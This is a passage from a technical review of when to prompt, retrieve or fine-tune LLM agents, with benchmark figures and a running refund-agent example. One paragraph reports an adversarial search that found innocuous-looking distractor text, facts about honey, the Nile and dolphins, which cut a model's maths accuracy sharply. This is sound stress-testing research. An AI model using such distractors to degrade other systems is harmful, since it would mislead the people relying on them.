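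One study tested three older models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on three tasks. Combining prompting and training worked best in seven of the nine pairings of model and task. Optimising only the prompt beat training only the weights in all eight pairings where the study could run both. For example, Llama 3 8B's score on HotpotQA rose from 31.6% to 46.9% with a better prompt and to 34.8% with training. Training was at a disadvantage because its examples came from a model with a plain prompt, which produced few correct answers to learn from.

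Ziems, Soylu and colleagues repeated the comparison with GRPO in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025). They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on three tasks: classifying bank customers' queries, protecting private data and finding evidence for claims.

| Method | Average score (%) | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | 66.3 | – |
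| Optimised prompt | 70.0 | 1.4 hours on one H100 processor |
| GRPO | 71.2 | 18.7 hours on two |
| Optimised prompt, then GRPO | 73.4 | Both of the above |

GRPO gained 1.2 points more than the optimised prompt but needed about 27 times as much processor time. Starting GRPO from the optimised prompt gave the best average. The benefit was largest for Llama on the evidence task, where GRPO alone scored 60.2%, hardly above the original 59.5%, but reached 68.3% with the optimised prompt. Ziems and colleagues think the optimised prompt produced more successful attempts for GRPO to reinforce.

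*ClusterFewshot* (2026) reran BetterTogether on school mathematics and found no such benefit. With the best of three prompt optimisers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.8% with an optimised prompt alone and 87.9% when it was trained first. The model may have had little room to improve on these problems.

A team that plans to train a model should still improve the prompt first. Doing so takes little effort compared with training, often makes the training more effective, and sometimes makes it unnecessary.

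### What constrained decoding guarantees

When the fault is a malformed tool call, a team may need neither a better prompt nor training. Constrained decoding, the method behind OpenAI's strict mode, prevents such calls. At each step, a separate program works out the set $A$ of tokens that the schema allows next. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

$$p'(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} & \text{if } v \in A \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

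Here $p(v)$ is the model's original probability for token $v$, and $p'(v)$ is the probability that the program uses to draw the next token.

Suppose the refund agent has reached the `method` argument, which must be `original_payment` or `gift_card`, and that each value is one token. The model gives a probability of 0.5 to `store_credit`, which the schema doesn't allow, and gives 0.3 to `gift_card` and 0.2 to `original_payment`. Constrained decoding removes `store_credit` and rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

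The call will now be valid, but it will probably send a gift card to a customer who asked for money back. Without the constraint, the model would have written an invalid value half the time. The shop's program would have rejected those calls, and the model could have tried again. Constrained decoding can therefore replace an error that the program would catch with one that goes unnoticed.

The schema also accepts a refund of $540 for a $54 kettle and an order number that doesn't exist. If the output reaches its length limit, the JSON may be incomplete. If the constraint covers the whole message and allows only tool calls, the agent can't ask the customer for consent. If it starts only when the model opens a call, the model still decides whether to call a tool.

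SFT eliminated malformed calls in Ouajdi and colleagues' experiment, but constrained decoding can also prevent them without training. A team that wants only valid syntax therefore has little reason to fine-tune if its software supports constrained decoding.

### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, suspect that the effort of following a strict format such as a JSON schema competes with the task itself. They repeated an experiment by Johnson and colleagues (2025) in which the model chooses tools in plain language. The prompt lists the tools, and the model writes some reasoning and then YES or NO beside each one.

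One study compared plain-language tool selection with standard tool calls in 8,560 trials of 14 models, using one scenario from customer service and one from mental health support. Models chose the right set of tools in 62.3% of trials with plain language and 47.4% with standard calls. Plain language caused 51 errors and standard calls caused 755, including output that the program couldn't read.

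Two models account for 627 of those 755 errors. One, Mistral 7B Instruct, has no built-in support for tool calls and failed every time. Models that were already good at standard calls gained little or did worse with plain language. GPT-5 went from 80.3% with standard calls to 81.9% in plain language, while Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 82.1% to 48.3%, though its data were incomplete. Claude Sonnet 4 gained the most, rising from 18.8% to 61.9%. All of these models are now old.

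The plain-language format also makes the model consider every tool in turn, which may help more than avoiding JSON does. None of the tools tested took arguments, and each trial had only one turn. The refund agent could use a similar list of tools to decide whether to check the policy, but `issue_refund` needs an order number, an amount and a method. Johnson and colleagues also reported 70% less variance with plain language, but the replication found no reduction.

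Format instructions can lower scores. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a study by Mittal in which requiring a particular answer format cut one model's accuracy on school mathematics from 93% to 27%.

But a model's score can fall even if its reasoning hasn't got worse. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking text that makes a model fail. When they added a few facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins to a prompt that already specified an answer format, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%. Most of its replies ended with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer, so the model may have solved many of the problems without reporting the answers.

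These studies specified a format in the prompt, so they don't measure the effect of constrained decoding. A sensible precaution is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the call that follows. Zhang and colleagues' model, for example, scored higher when it wrote out its reasoning before each call.

### How many instructions a prompt can carry

If developers add an instruction to the prompt for each fault, the agent will eventually start to miss some of the instructions. Kutomanov measured this limit with an artificial task. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each for replacing one word with another. A program can then check every replacement.

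Under the easiest conditions, with a short text and few words to replace, GPT-4o mini (a small model from 2024) could handle 37 or 38 replacement rules with 95% of replacements correct. When every word needed replacing, the limit fell to 18 or 19 rules. The model applied rules near the end of the list less reliably than those at the start.

These numbers don't apply directly to an agent's prompt. Current models can probably follow more rules, but real instructions are longer and often depend on conditions. Kutomanov's review cites a study by Eliav in which five models almost never followed all of their rules once there were 80. In another study, AgentIF, even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions taken from real agent applications. Liu and colleagues' four instructions are well within such limits, but a 195-line prompt from GEPA may exceed them.

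Models also tend to drift from the required format in long conversations. In SEQUOR, another study in the review, models had to obey constraints such as style and format over 50 turns. Compliance fell by more than 11% with one constraint and by more than 38% with several. Repeating the instructions can help. In MMMT-IF, models answered questions about images for up to 20 turns while the list of requirements grew. Restating every requirement at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average.

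A team whose agent drifts from the required format should try restating the format rule near the end of the input before training the model. For JSON, constrained decoding is safer because the program applies the same check on every turn. Training is more useful for requirements that no program can enforce, such as tone or a long set of conditional rules. In AdvancedIF, reinforcement learning that rewarded meeting every requirement raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 points.

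### A behaviour that prompting could not produce

In *Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models*, Jünger, Lovelace and colleagues (2026) had to train Dream-7B because prompting failed. Dream-7B is a diffusion language model, which drafts a whole answer at once and refines it in several passes. Their method searches for documents using names that appear in the draft, so it needs the model to write out its reasoning. Dream-7B almost never did this when prompted to reason step by step, even with worked examples.

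They then used SFT on reasoning that GPT-4o mini had written for similar questions. This table gives the results for 500 test questions, with seven retrieved passages for each:

| Output | Dream-7B (%) | After SFT (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | After SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with reasoning | 1 | 44 | 32 | 44 |
| Correct, without reasoning | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong or unreadable | 72 | 56 | 68 | 56 |

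The rise from 1% to 44% mostly reflects the change in format. Dream-7B already answered 28% of the questions correctly, nearly always without reasoning, so training raised its accuracy by 16 points. Qwen2.5-7B, a conventional model of the same size, already reasoned when asked, and the same training raised its accuracy by 12 points.

Before training, a team can count how often its best prompt produces the behaviour it wants. If the behaviour almost never appears, as with Dream-7B, SFT on examples from another model is a more promising first step than GRPO.

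## Comparisons of training with retrieval

Retrieved documents, such as the kitchenware shop's refund policy, mainly supply facts. Retrieved episodes, such as an earlier chat about a leaking kettle, show the agent what to do at each step, so retrieving them is a direct alternative to training the agent on the same behaviour.

### Retrieving past episodes

*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues at Naver Labs Europe, 2026) tested training and retrieved episodes, separately and together, on four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in two text-based simulations. ALFWorld has household tasks, such as putting a candle in a drawer. ScienceWorld has school science tasks, such as boiling a liquid or testing whether a material conducts electricity. In both, the model writes one command per turn and reads the result.

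The models trained on easy task types and never on hard ones. In ALFWorld, the easy types include moving an object and cleaning an object before moving it, while the hard types involve heating an object, cooling one or moving two. Training used SFT with LoRA on successful episodes from a scripted expert.

The retrieval program compares the new task's description with those of recorded tasks and adds the two closest episodes to the system prompt. For hard test tasks, it searches a separate bank of expert episodes from hard task types. Each cell in the table below gives the success rate (%) on new easy tasks, then on hard ones.

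| Model | Retrieval alone | LoRA alone | LoRA, episodes added only at test time | LoRA trained with episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALFWorld** | | | | |
| Ministral 3-8B | 54.8 / 47.5 | 98.6 / 34.4 | 97.3 / 67.2 | 97.3 / 88.5 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 20.6 / 4.9 | 61.6 / 1.6 | 57.5 / 3.3 | 86.3 / 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.6 / 70.5 | 86.3 / 21.3 | 89.0 / 70.5 | 84.9 / 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 67.1 / 54.1 | 98.6 / 23.0 | 82.2 / 68.9 | 97.3 / 91.8 |
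| **ScienceWorld** | | | | |
| Ministral 3-8B | 43.5 / 18.8 | 38.8 / 15.6 | 54.1 / 28.1 | 58.8 / 42.2 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 10.6 / 6.3 | 8.2 / 6.3 | 15.3 / 7.8 | 31.8 / 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.5 / 6.2 | 24.7 / 7.8 | 25.9 / 23.4 | 38.8 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 20.0 / 15.6 | 43.5 / 14.1 | 34.1 / 12.5 | 50.6 / 29.7 |

On ALFWorld, LoRA alone made Ministral almost perfect at the kinds of task it had trained on, but retrieval alone did better on hard tasks. Training with retrieved episodes kept nearly all of LoRA's advantage on familiar kinds of task and raised the score on hard tasks to 88.5%.

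That figure is more fairly compared with the 67.2% scored by the LoRA model that received the same episodes at test time. By that comparison, training with episodes added about 21 points, and it had a statistically clear advantage in six of the eight combinations of model and simulation. The 34.4% for LoRA alone is a slightly unfair baseline, because the bank contained expert episodes of the hard types and the plain LoRA model had seen none.

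Both exceptions are on ScienceWorld. Qwen2.5-7B gained only six points on the hard tasks, which could be due to chance with 64 tests. Gemma improved from 8.2% to 31.8% on the easy tasks but stayed at about 6% on the hard ones.

A team with expert episodes of the hard tasks could also train on them. After LoRA training on all six ALFWorld task types, Qwen2.5-7B solved 94.1% of the standard test. After training on the easy types with retrieved episodes, it solved about 87% of the easy and hard tasks combined. The main advantage of retrieval here is that a team can add a new task type without training again.

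Retrieval alone was almost as good as LoRA for Qwen2.5-7B on the easy ALFWorld tasks (81.6% against 86.3%, a difference of three or four tasks). This counts against the "fine-tune for behaviour" half of the rule of thumb. However, Ferraz and colleagues suspect that this model's original training data included ALFWorld or something very like it, and the other three models did much better with LoRA than with retrieval alone.

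### Why training with episodes helps

When the input $x$ in the SFT loss contains an episode of a similar task, the expert's next action often resembles an action in that episode. The model can then lower its loss by finding the matching step and changing the object names. This skill also works on new types of task if the bank has a suitable episode. A model that trains without episodes has to store the procedures in its weights, and a procedure for cleaning a plate is little help for heating a potato.

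Gemma's results on ALFWorld fit this explanation. The LoRA model solved 3.3% of the hard tasks when it was given relevant episodes but had not been trained to use them, and 73.8% after training with episodes.

The number of retrieved episodes also matters. Without training, Ministral solved 39% of all ALFWorld tasks with one episode, 51% with two and 64% with four. On ScienceWorld, it stopped improving after two episodes. Retrieving two episodes lengthened the average ALFWorld prompt from about 490 tokens to 3,100, but the agent finished in fewer steps, so the whole test took only 6% longer.

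Ferraz and colleagues also noticed that, with Llama 3.1 8B, success in the simulations often kept rising long after the loss on held-out examples had started to get worse. A team that keeps the version with the lowest loss may therefore stop training too early.

### Missing, unrelated and failed episodes

The expert bank is an ideal case, so Ferraz and colleagues replaced it with worse banks and tested Ministral again on the hard tasks. Each cell gives the success rate (%) on ALFWorld, then on ScienceWorld, averaged over three runs.

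| Episodes available | No training | LoRA | LoRA trained with episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full expert bank | 44.3 / 20.3 | 68.3 / 31.2 | 91.8 / 47.9 |
| Five expert episodes per hard task type | 36.1 / 22.9 | 50.8 / 22.9 | 83.6 / 54.7 |
| Episodes from a larger Qwen model | 44.3 / 26.6 | 65.6 / 33.9 | 90.2 / 38.0 |
| Expert episodes of easy types only | 8.7 / 15.6 | 29.5 / 12.5 | 41.5 / 9.4 |
| First attempts at the test tasks | 0.0 / 7.8 | 31.1 / 6.2 | 60.7 / 4.7 |
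| None | 0.0 / 4.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 30.6 / 3.1 |

A bank of only 15 ALFWorld episodes, five for each hard type, gave 83.6%, compared with 91.8% for the full bank of 1,805. If the kitchenware shop began to offer exchanges, its agent might need only a handful of well-chosen records, although neither simulation involves customers or JSON tool calls.

The relevance of the episodes mattered much more than their number. With only easy episodes in the bank, the ALFWorld score fell to 41.5%, and with no episodes it was no better than after ordinary LoRA. On ScienceWorld, the agent trained with episodes scored 3.1% without them, compared with 14.6% for the ordinary LoRA agent. Llama 3.1 8B trained with episodes fell from 80.3% to 14.8% on ALFWorld when the bank was empty, below the 21.3% for ordinary LoRA.

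An agent trained only with relevant episodes can thus come to depend on them. Its performance may drop more than that of an agent trained without retrieval when search fails or a request is unlike any in the bank. Including some training examples without episodes is an obvious precaution, but the study did not test it.

The most surprising result came from giving the agent trained with episodes access to first attempts at the hard ALFWorld tasks. All 61 attempts had failed, yet access to them raised the agent's success rate from 30.6% to 60.7%. Ferraz and colleagues interpret this as learning from failure. The records may also have helped simply by listing what was in each room.

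On ScienceWorld, the first attempts did not help, and adding them to the full expert bank lowered the score from 47.9% to 29.7%. A shop that automatically saves every chat for later retrieval could make its agent worse in the same way, so it should check which chats go into the bank.

### Putting new facts into the weights

Early comparisons favoured retrieval for facts. In 2023, Ovadia and colleagues found that retrieval worked better than further training on text containing the facts, as recounted in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). Paraphrasing that text in many ways made the training more effective.

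Abonizio and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, an old model, using 117 news articles about events after its training data ended. Further training on the original articles improved its answers only modestly. Training on many rewritten versions of each article helped much more. It seemed to take around 20 versions, although the researchers remark that one or two ought to be enough.

Retrieving whole articles worked nearly as well as giving the model the correct article by hand, but accuracy dropped sharply when the program retrieved five short chunks instead. Retrieval also often lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks by more than training did, perhaps because news articles distract the model when the question is about science. Unlike forgetting caused by training, this harm disappears once the program stops adding the articles.

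One recent comparison seems to contradict the preference for retrieval. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three old 7B models on multiple-choice questions about events in 2024. Each question required the model to combine several pieces of information, and guessing would score 25%.

| Model | No new information (%) | Further training on the articles (%) | Retrieval (%) | SFT on questions and answers (%) |
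|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

SFT beat retrieval by 13 to 16 points, but it had advantages besides learning the facts. The SFT models were trained on this kind of multiple-choice question and had an extra output layer for picking an option, while the retrieval models received no further training. Language models also wrote both the training and the test questions from the same articles, so the SFT models may have learned patterns in how such questions are written. No model in the comparison was both trained on the task and given retrieval. The clearest result is that training on the articles alone helped only a little, which Abonizio and colleagues also found.

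### How new facts cause false answers

SFT on new facts can also make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. Gekhman and colleagues reported this in 2024, and Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced it in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). Kaplan and colleagues sorted simple questions, such as what a country's capital is, by whether a model always or never answered them correctly. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tested it on other facts it had known before training.

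In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-back facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and accuracy on the held-back facts fell to 78%. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

This supports the earlier prediction that models learn format first during SFT. It also means that brief training on format may do little harm to a model's knowledge, even when some examples contain unfamiliar facts.

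Kaplan and colleagues then investigated the cause by training the model on invented facts. When the made-up places had realistic names, learning about them damaged the model's knowledge of real places, and the damage grew with the number of facts. The model forgot almost nothing when the names were random codes, even after a million new facts. It evidently had room for more facts, so the problem is interference between similar ones. A shop's new refund policy may therefore be a bad candidate for training, because it closely resembles the old one, though the experiment did not test facts that replace others.

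Two changes to the training reduced the damage. One was to update only the model's attention layers, which kept accuracy on the held-back facts at 93% but also stopped the model from learning the new facts. The other, self-distillation, adds a penalty to the SFT loss. In simplified form, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{snap}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

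Here $\pi_{\text{snap}}$ is a frozen copy of the model that has learned the format but none of the new facts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the model learned almost as many new facts as before and lost only about 2 points on the old ones, instead of 15. This fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that forgetting increases with the KL divergence from the original model. Kaplan and colleagues found that LoRA, which most agent experiments use, gave little protection against forgetting at any size they tried.

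According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), false answers increase most when all the training facts of one type are new to the model, as a shop's policies would be, even if new facts are a small share of the data overall. Adding a few known facts late in training reduced the problem.

SFT on unfamiliar facts can also teach a model to guess. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) removed such facts from 3,468 general-purpose training examples. Before SFT, they asked the model several questions about each claim in the example answers and kept the claim only if the model could recall it fairly consistently. They kept about 79% of the factual claims.

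In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on either the original or the filtered answers, and each version was then asked for biographies of 500 people. Filtering raised the share of claims that were correct from 36% to 56%. But the filtered model also declined to answer 252 times, up from 4, and the number of correct claims fell by half. An older filter, which keeps claims to which the model assigns a high probability, raised the share to 45% with almost no loss of correct claims.

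Becker and colleagues count only claims that the model must supply from memory. If the prompt already contains a fact, repeating it in the answer doesn't teach the model to guess. This is another reason to include the policy document in the refund agent's training examples. Without it, the agent learns to state a refund window from memory.

Training on facts is most reasonable when the facts are stable and the team can produce many varied versions of them. When policies change, editing a document is easier than retraining the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that retrieval works with models whose weights are private and lets users trace an answer to a particular passage.

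### Training a model to use retrieved text

Finding the right document doesn't guarantee that the model will use it correctly. Gorilla and RAFT, both published in 2024, addressed this by putting retrieved text into the training examples. Gorilla trained a model to choose a single call to an API (an interface to other software), and RAFT trained one to answer questions while ignoring irrelevant documents.

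In *SimCRAFT*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to agents that plan a whole sequence of tool calls. Their agent analyses satellite images with 36 tools. For each request, the program retrieves up to two standard procedures, which are worked examples of similar analyses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on 13,503 synthetic episodes, each with its retrieved procedures in the input.

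They also spoiled some of the procedures. The program had a 15% chance of swapping a procedure for an unrelated one or changing a detail, such as the name of the satellite. The target output was always the correct sequence of calls, so copying a spoiled procedure increased the loss. For the refund agent, an equivalent example would contain the policy for unopened goods, or another product's refund window, while the correct reply would still follow the rule for faulty kettles.

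On 324 tasks written by experts, success meant that the planned calls were valid and followed the right order:

| Model and method | Successful plans (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with retrieval, no training | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with SFT, no retrieval | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained with partly spoiled procedures | 79.4 |
| GPT-4 with retrieval, no training | 82.6 |

On a separate test of 500 synthetic tasks, SFT without retrieval scored 73.6%. Training with accurate procedures raised the score to 78.6%, and corrupting some of them raised it to 83.2%, but at a noise probability of 50% it fell to 76.9%. The retrieved procedures and the expert tasks came from the same earlier project, which may have favoured retrieval. The tools were simulated, so these scores measure planning and not the quality of the final maps.

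*Knowledge Augmented Finetuning Matters in both RAG and Agent Based Dialog Systems* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result using about 3,000 real conversations between a mobile phone company's staff and its customers. The study measured how often each system gave the customer the requested information. GPT-2 trained without retrieval did so 1.1% of the time, GPT-3.5 with retrieval and a prompt about 6%, and GPT-2 trained with retrieved text 14.5%.

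In the agent version, training also improved the choice of database. For product questions, accuracy rose from 46.8% with five examples in the prompt to 58.0% with training. These models are very old. Even the best system usually failed to give the information, partly because the search ranked the right product first only 5% to 8% of the time.

A team can also train the search component. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) tested this on PopQA with four systems whose answering models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Average exact-match accuracy was 12.6% with no training, 18.2% after training only the search, 32.1% after training only the answering model and 40.6% after training both. The gain from training the answering model probably came partly from its learning to give short answers in the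 expected form, because accuracy rose well above the 17.4% of cases in which the search found a relevant document.

### Combining training and retrieval

Results from Ferraz, Wang, Cai and their colleagues suggest that training and retrieval work best together. In each study, a model trained with retrieved text usually did better than one with only training or only retrieval, and the advantage was largest on unfamiliar tasks. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, Ministral did equally well with LoRA alone, so a team whose tasks rarely change could leave out the retrieved episodes to save tokens.

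All of these trained models are small. Without additional training, GPT-4, now an old model, scored slightly higher than SimCRAFT's 7B model when both used retrieval. Current large models may already use retrieved text well enough that training would add little, but none of these studies trained one.

The rule of thumb is to retrieve for facts and fine-tune for behaviour. The first half holds up well, especially when the facts change. The second half is too narrow, because retrieved episodes can also change behaviour and a model may need training to use retrieved facts properly.

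The refund agent's developers can find out which part to improve by pasting in the correct policy by hand for the cases the agent gets wrong. If the agent then succeeds, they should fix the search. If it still fails and a clearer prompt doesn't help, they should train it on examples that contain retrieved policies, including some irrelevant ones.

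## Measurements of how much behaviour varies between runs

Most comparisons of training with prompting and retrieval report an average score. The average doesn't show whether the refund agent is slightly unreliable on every case or perfect on most and hopeless on a few. To find out, researchers repeat the same tasks, and they need to separate three sources of variation:

- Sampling: the same model reads the same input twice and acts differently.
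- Rewording: the customer writes "my kettle leaks, please refund me" instead of "I want my money back".
- Retraining: a team trains the same model on the same data again and gets an agent with different habits.

Variation from retraining gets the least attention, partly because it costs the most to test. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in general, warns that independent runs of the same algorithm can produce different behaviour. When a study trains each model only once, some of the difference between two methods may be due to variation between training runs.

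### Why temperature zero does not remove sampling variation

The temperature setting controls how randomly each token is chosen. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so identical inputs should give identical outputs, but with hosted models the outputs often differ.

The variation starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model adds up a huge number of products, and the order affects the last digits in the same way.

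Rounding would give the same result every time if the additions were always done in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, explains that servers process requests in batches, and that the order of additions can depend on the batch size. The probabilities for one customer's message therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how such a tiny difference can change which token ranks first when two are almost tied. If the two are `get_order` and `check_policy`, that change also alters the rest of the episode.

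Average scores can vary little between runs. In *MemCode* (2026), the best and worst of six runs of a memory system with GPT-4o mini at temperature zero differed by 13 answers out of 1,540. More than 13 answers may have changed, since gains and losses cancel out in a total. The ten-seed test by Liu and colleagues showed more variation in multi-turn conversations. In customer-service tests, the simulated customer's messages also change from run to run, as *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) notes, so some of the measured variation doesn't come from the agent.

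A team that runs its own model can remove the batch effect with software that keeps the order of additions constant. But this guarantees the same output only when the input text is identical, and customers rarely send exactly the same text twice.

### What pass^k adds to an average

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, it succeeds in all eight independent runs with probability $p^8$. Averaging this over tasks gives pass^8. A related measure, pass@8, is the probability of at least one success in eight runs. The table compares four imaginary agents.

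| Agent | Average success | pass^8 | pass@8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 43% | 100% | 0.64 |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and 80% of the time on the rest | 90% | 58% | 100% | 0.68 |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Always fails | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The first agent's pass^8 is $0.9^8 = 0.43$, and the second's is $(1 + 0.8^8)/2 = 0.58$. A shop would probably prefer the third agent, because staff could handle the 10% of cases it always fails, whereas the first agent could fail on any case.

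For a given average success rate $\bar p$, pass^k lies between $\bar p^{\,k}$ and $\bar p$. It is lowest when all tasks are equally hard for the agent. Readers can use these bounds to quickly estimate the range of pass^k when a report includes only an average.

The last column uses a consistency score from Rabanser and colleagues, which works out as

$$C = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t)$$

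Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs that succeeded on task $t$. The score is 0 when the agent succeeds in half its runs on each task, and 1 when repeated runs of the same task always agree. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score measures only consistency and should be reported alongside accuracy.

Neither measure is very informative about a single task. An agent with a 69% chance of success on each run still has a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

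### τ-bench and the reliability of current agents

τ-bench, by Yao and colleagues, has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o solved fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 in retail, the chance of solving the same task in all eight runs, was below 25%. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, which adds telecoms tasks in which the simulated customer can also use tools.

Average scores are now much higher, but current pass^k scores are harder to find. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page lists a 2026 result for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on τ²-bench, which averaged 84.4% in retail and 81.5% in airline over four runs. The airline average is compatible with a pass^4 anywhere from 44% to 81.5%. Training studies often report averages too. In *Firefly* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's retail score from 49.1% to 62.7%, but a 62.7% average is compatible with a pass^4 as low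 as 15%.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton ran 15 models five times per task, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. They used only 26 of the airline tasks, because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The *Provider* page of the group's online dashboard lists Gemini 2.5 Flash with 59.0% accuracy on these tasks and a consistency score of 0.75, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro with 82.1% and 0.81. The consistency score covers paths and resources as well as outcomes.

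Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. But large models were more consistent on multiple-choice questions in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025), which asked each question ten times. Models with 2 to 8 billion parameters typically answered 50% to 80% of questions consistently, and models with 50 to 80 billion did much better. The results may differ because multiple-choice questions don't let a model choose between ways of solving a task.

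The studies' findings also differ on what varies between an agent's runs. In the Princeton tests, agents chose similar kinds of action but in varying order. Yagubyan found the order fairly stable (0.87, where 1 is identical) and the arguments less so (0.69). Accuracy was 90.2% on tasks with a stable order and 61.2% on tasks with an unstable one.

Some of this variation can be reduced without training. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that clearer task instructions made agents more reliable, though repeated runs could still follow different plans.

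### Consistency before and after fine-tuning

Very few studies measure how consistent an agent is across repeated runs both before and after fine-tuning. The most detailed is *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its agent translates a question into formal logic, uses a program called Z3 to check whether the statements can all be true at once, and revises its work until it has an answer.

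A teacher model attempted each problem several times, and the training data consisted of the attempts that reached the right answer with a working, relevant logic program. Three Qwen models were trained on these attempts with SFT, then on pairs of good and bad attempts with DPO. Each model tried 7,254 problems four times.

| Model | Average before / SFT / DPO (%) | pass^4 before / SFT / DPO (%) |
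|---|---|---|
| 4B | 85.6 / 96.0 / 97.0 | 64.1 / 89.2 / 91.7 |
| 9B | 94.8 / 97.2 / 97.7 | 85.8 / 92.3 / 93.4 |
| 27B | 99.1 / 98.9 / 99.5 | 97.7 / 97.1 / 98.6 |

SFT helped the smallest model most and made the largest, which was already almost perfect, slightly worse. Most of the 4B model's 28-point gain in pass^4 follows from its 11-point gain in average success, because raising the average from 85.6% to 97.0% raises the lowest possible pass^4 from 54% to 89%. For all three models, the logic programs from separate attempts became more alike in structure after training, which is more direct evidence of lower variance.

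Prompting achieved about half of the gain from training. On 180 held-out problems, the untrained 4B model had a pass^4 of 39.5%. Prompting the model to revise its own answers (self-refinement) raised this to 57.2%, and training raised it to 74.3% with less than a third as many tokens as self-refinement.

The benefit of DPO may come from the extra training rather than the preference pairs. On five harder tests, DPO reached a pass^4 of 43.9%, and more SFT with the same compute reached 44.0%. SFT on the final answers alone reached only 12.6%, so the examples needed to show the whole process.

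SFT doesn't remove all variation. In *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026), a robot-planning model trained with SFT attempted each task ten times. On one test set, it succeeded in all ten attempts on 61% of tasks, in some on 36% and in none on 3%.

Broader evidence on reinforcement learning comes from models without tools. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with their starting points on mathematics and physics, with eight attempts per problem. In the 16 cases where the original model already had enough tokens to finish, training increased the share of finished physics answers that were correct. Problems that the original model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. Training mostly made the models succeed more often on problems they could already solve sometimes.

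### Cousin prompts

Repeated runs of one prompt don't test rewording. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, did so with "cousin prompts", which ask for nearly the same thing in slightly different ways. They began with the 541 prompts of IFEval, a benchmark whose format requirements a program can check. A language model then wrote nine cousins for each prompt, three of each kind:

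| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | A blog post on sleeping well, with at least 400 words |
| Rephrased | The same request in other words |
| Extra requirement | The same request, plus blank lines between paragraphs |
| Changed requirement or task | The same post, with around 450 words |

Another model received the scoring code and rejected cousins that were contradictory or impossible to score. The extra requirement doesn't count towards the score. A model passes a case under reliable@10 only if it meets the scored requirements in the original and all nine cousins.

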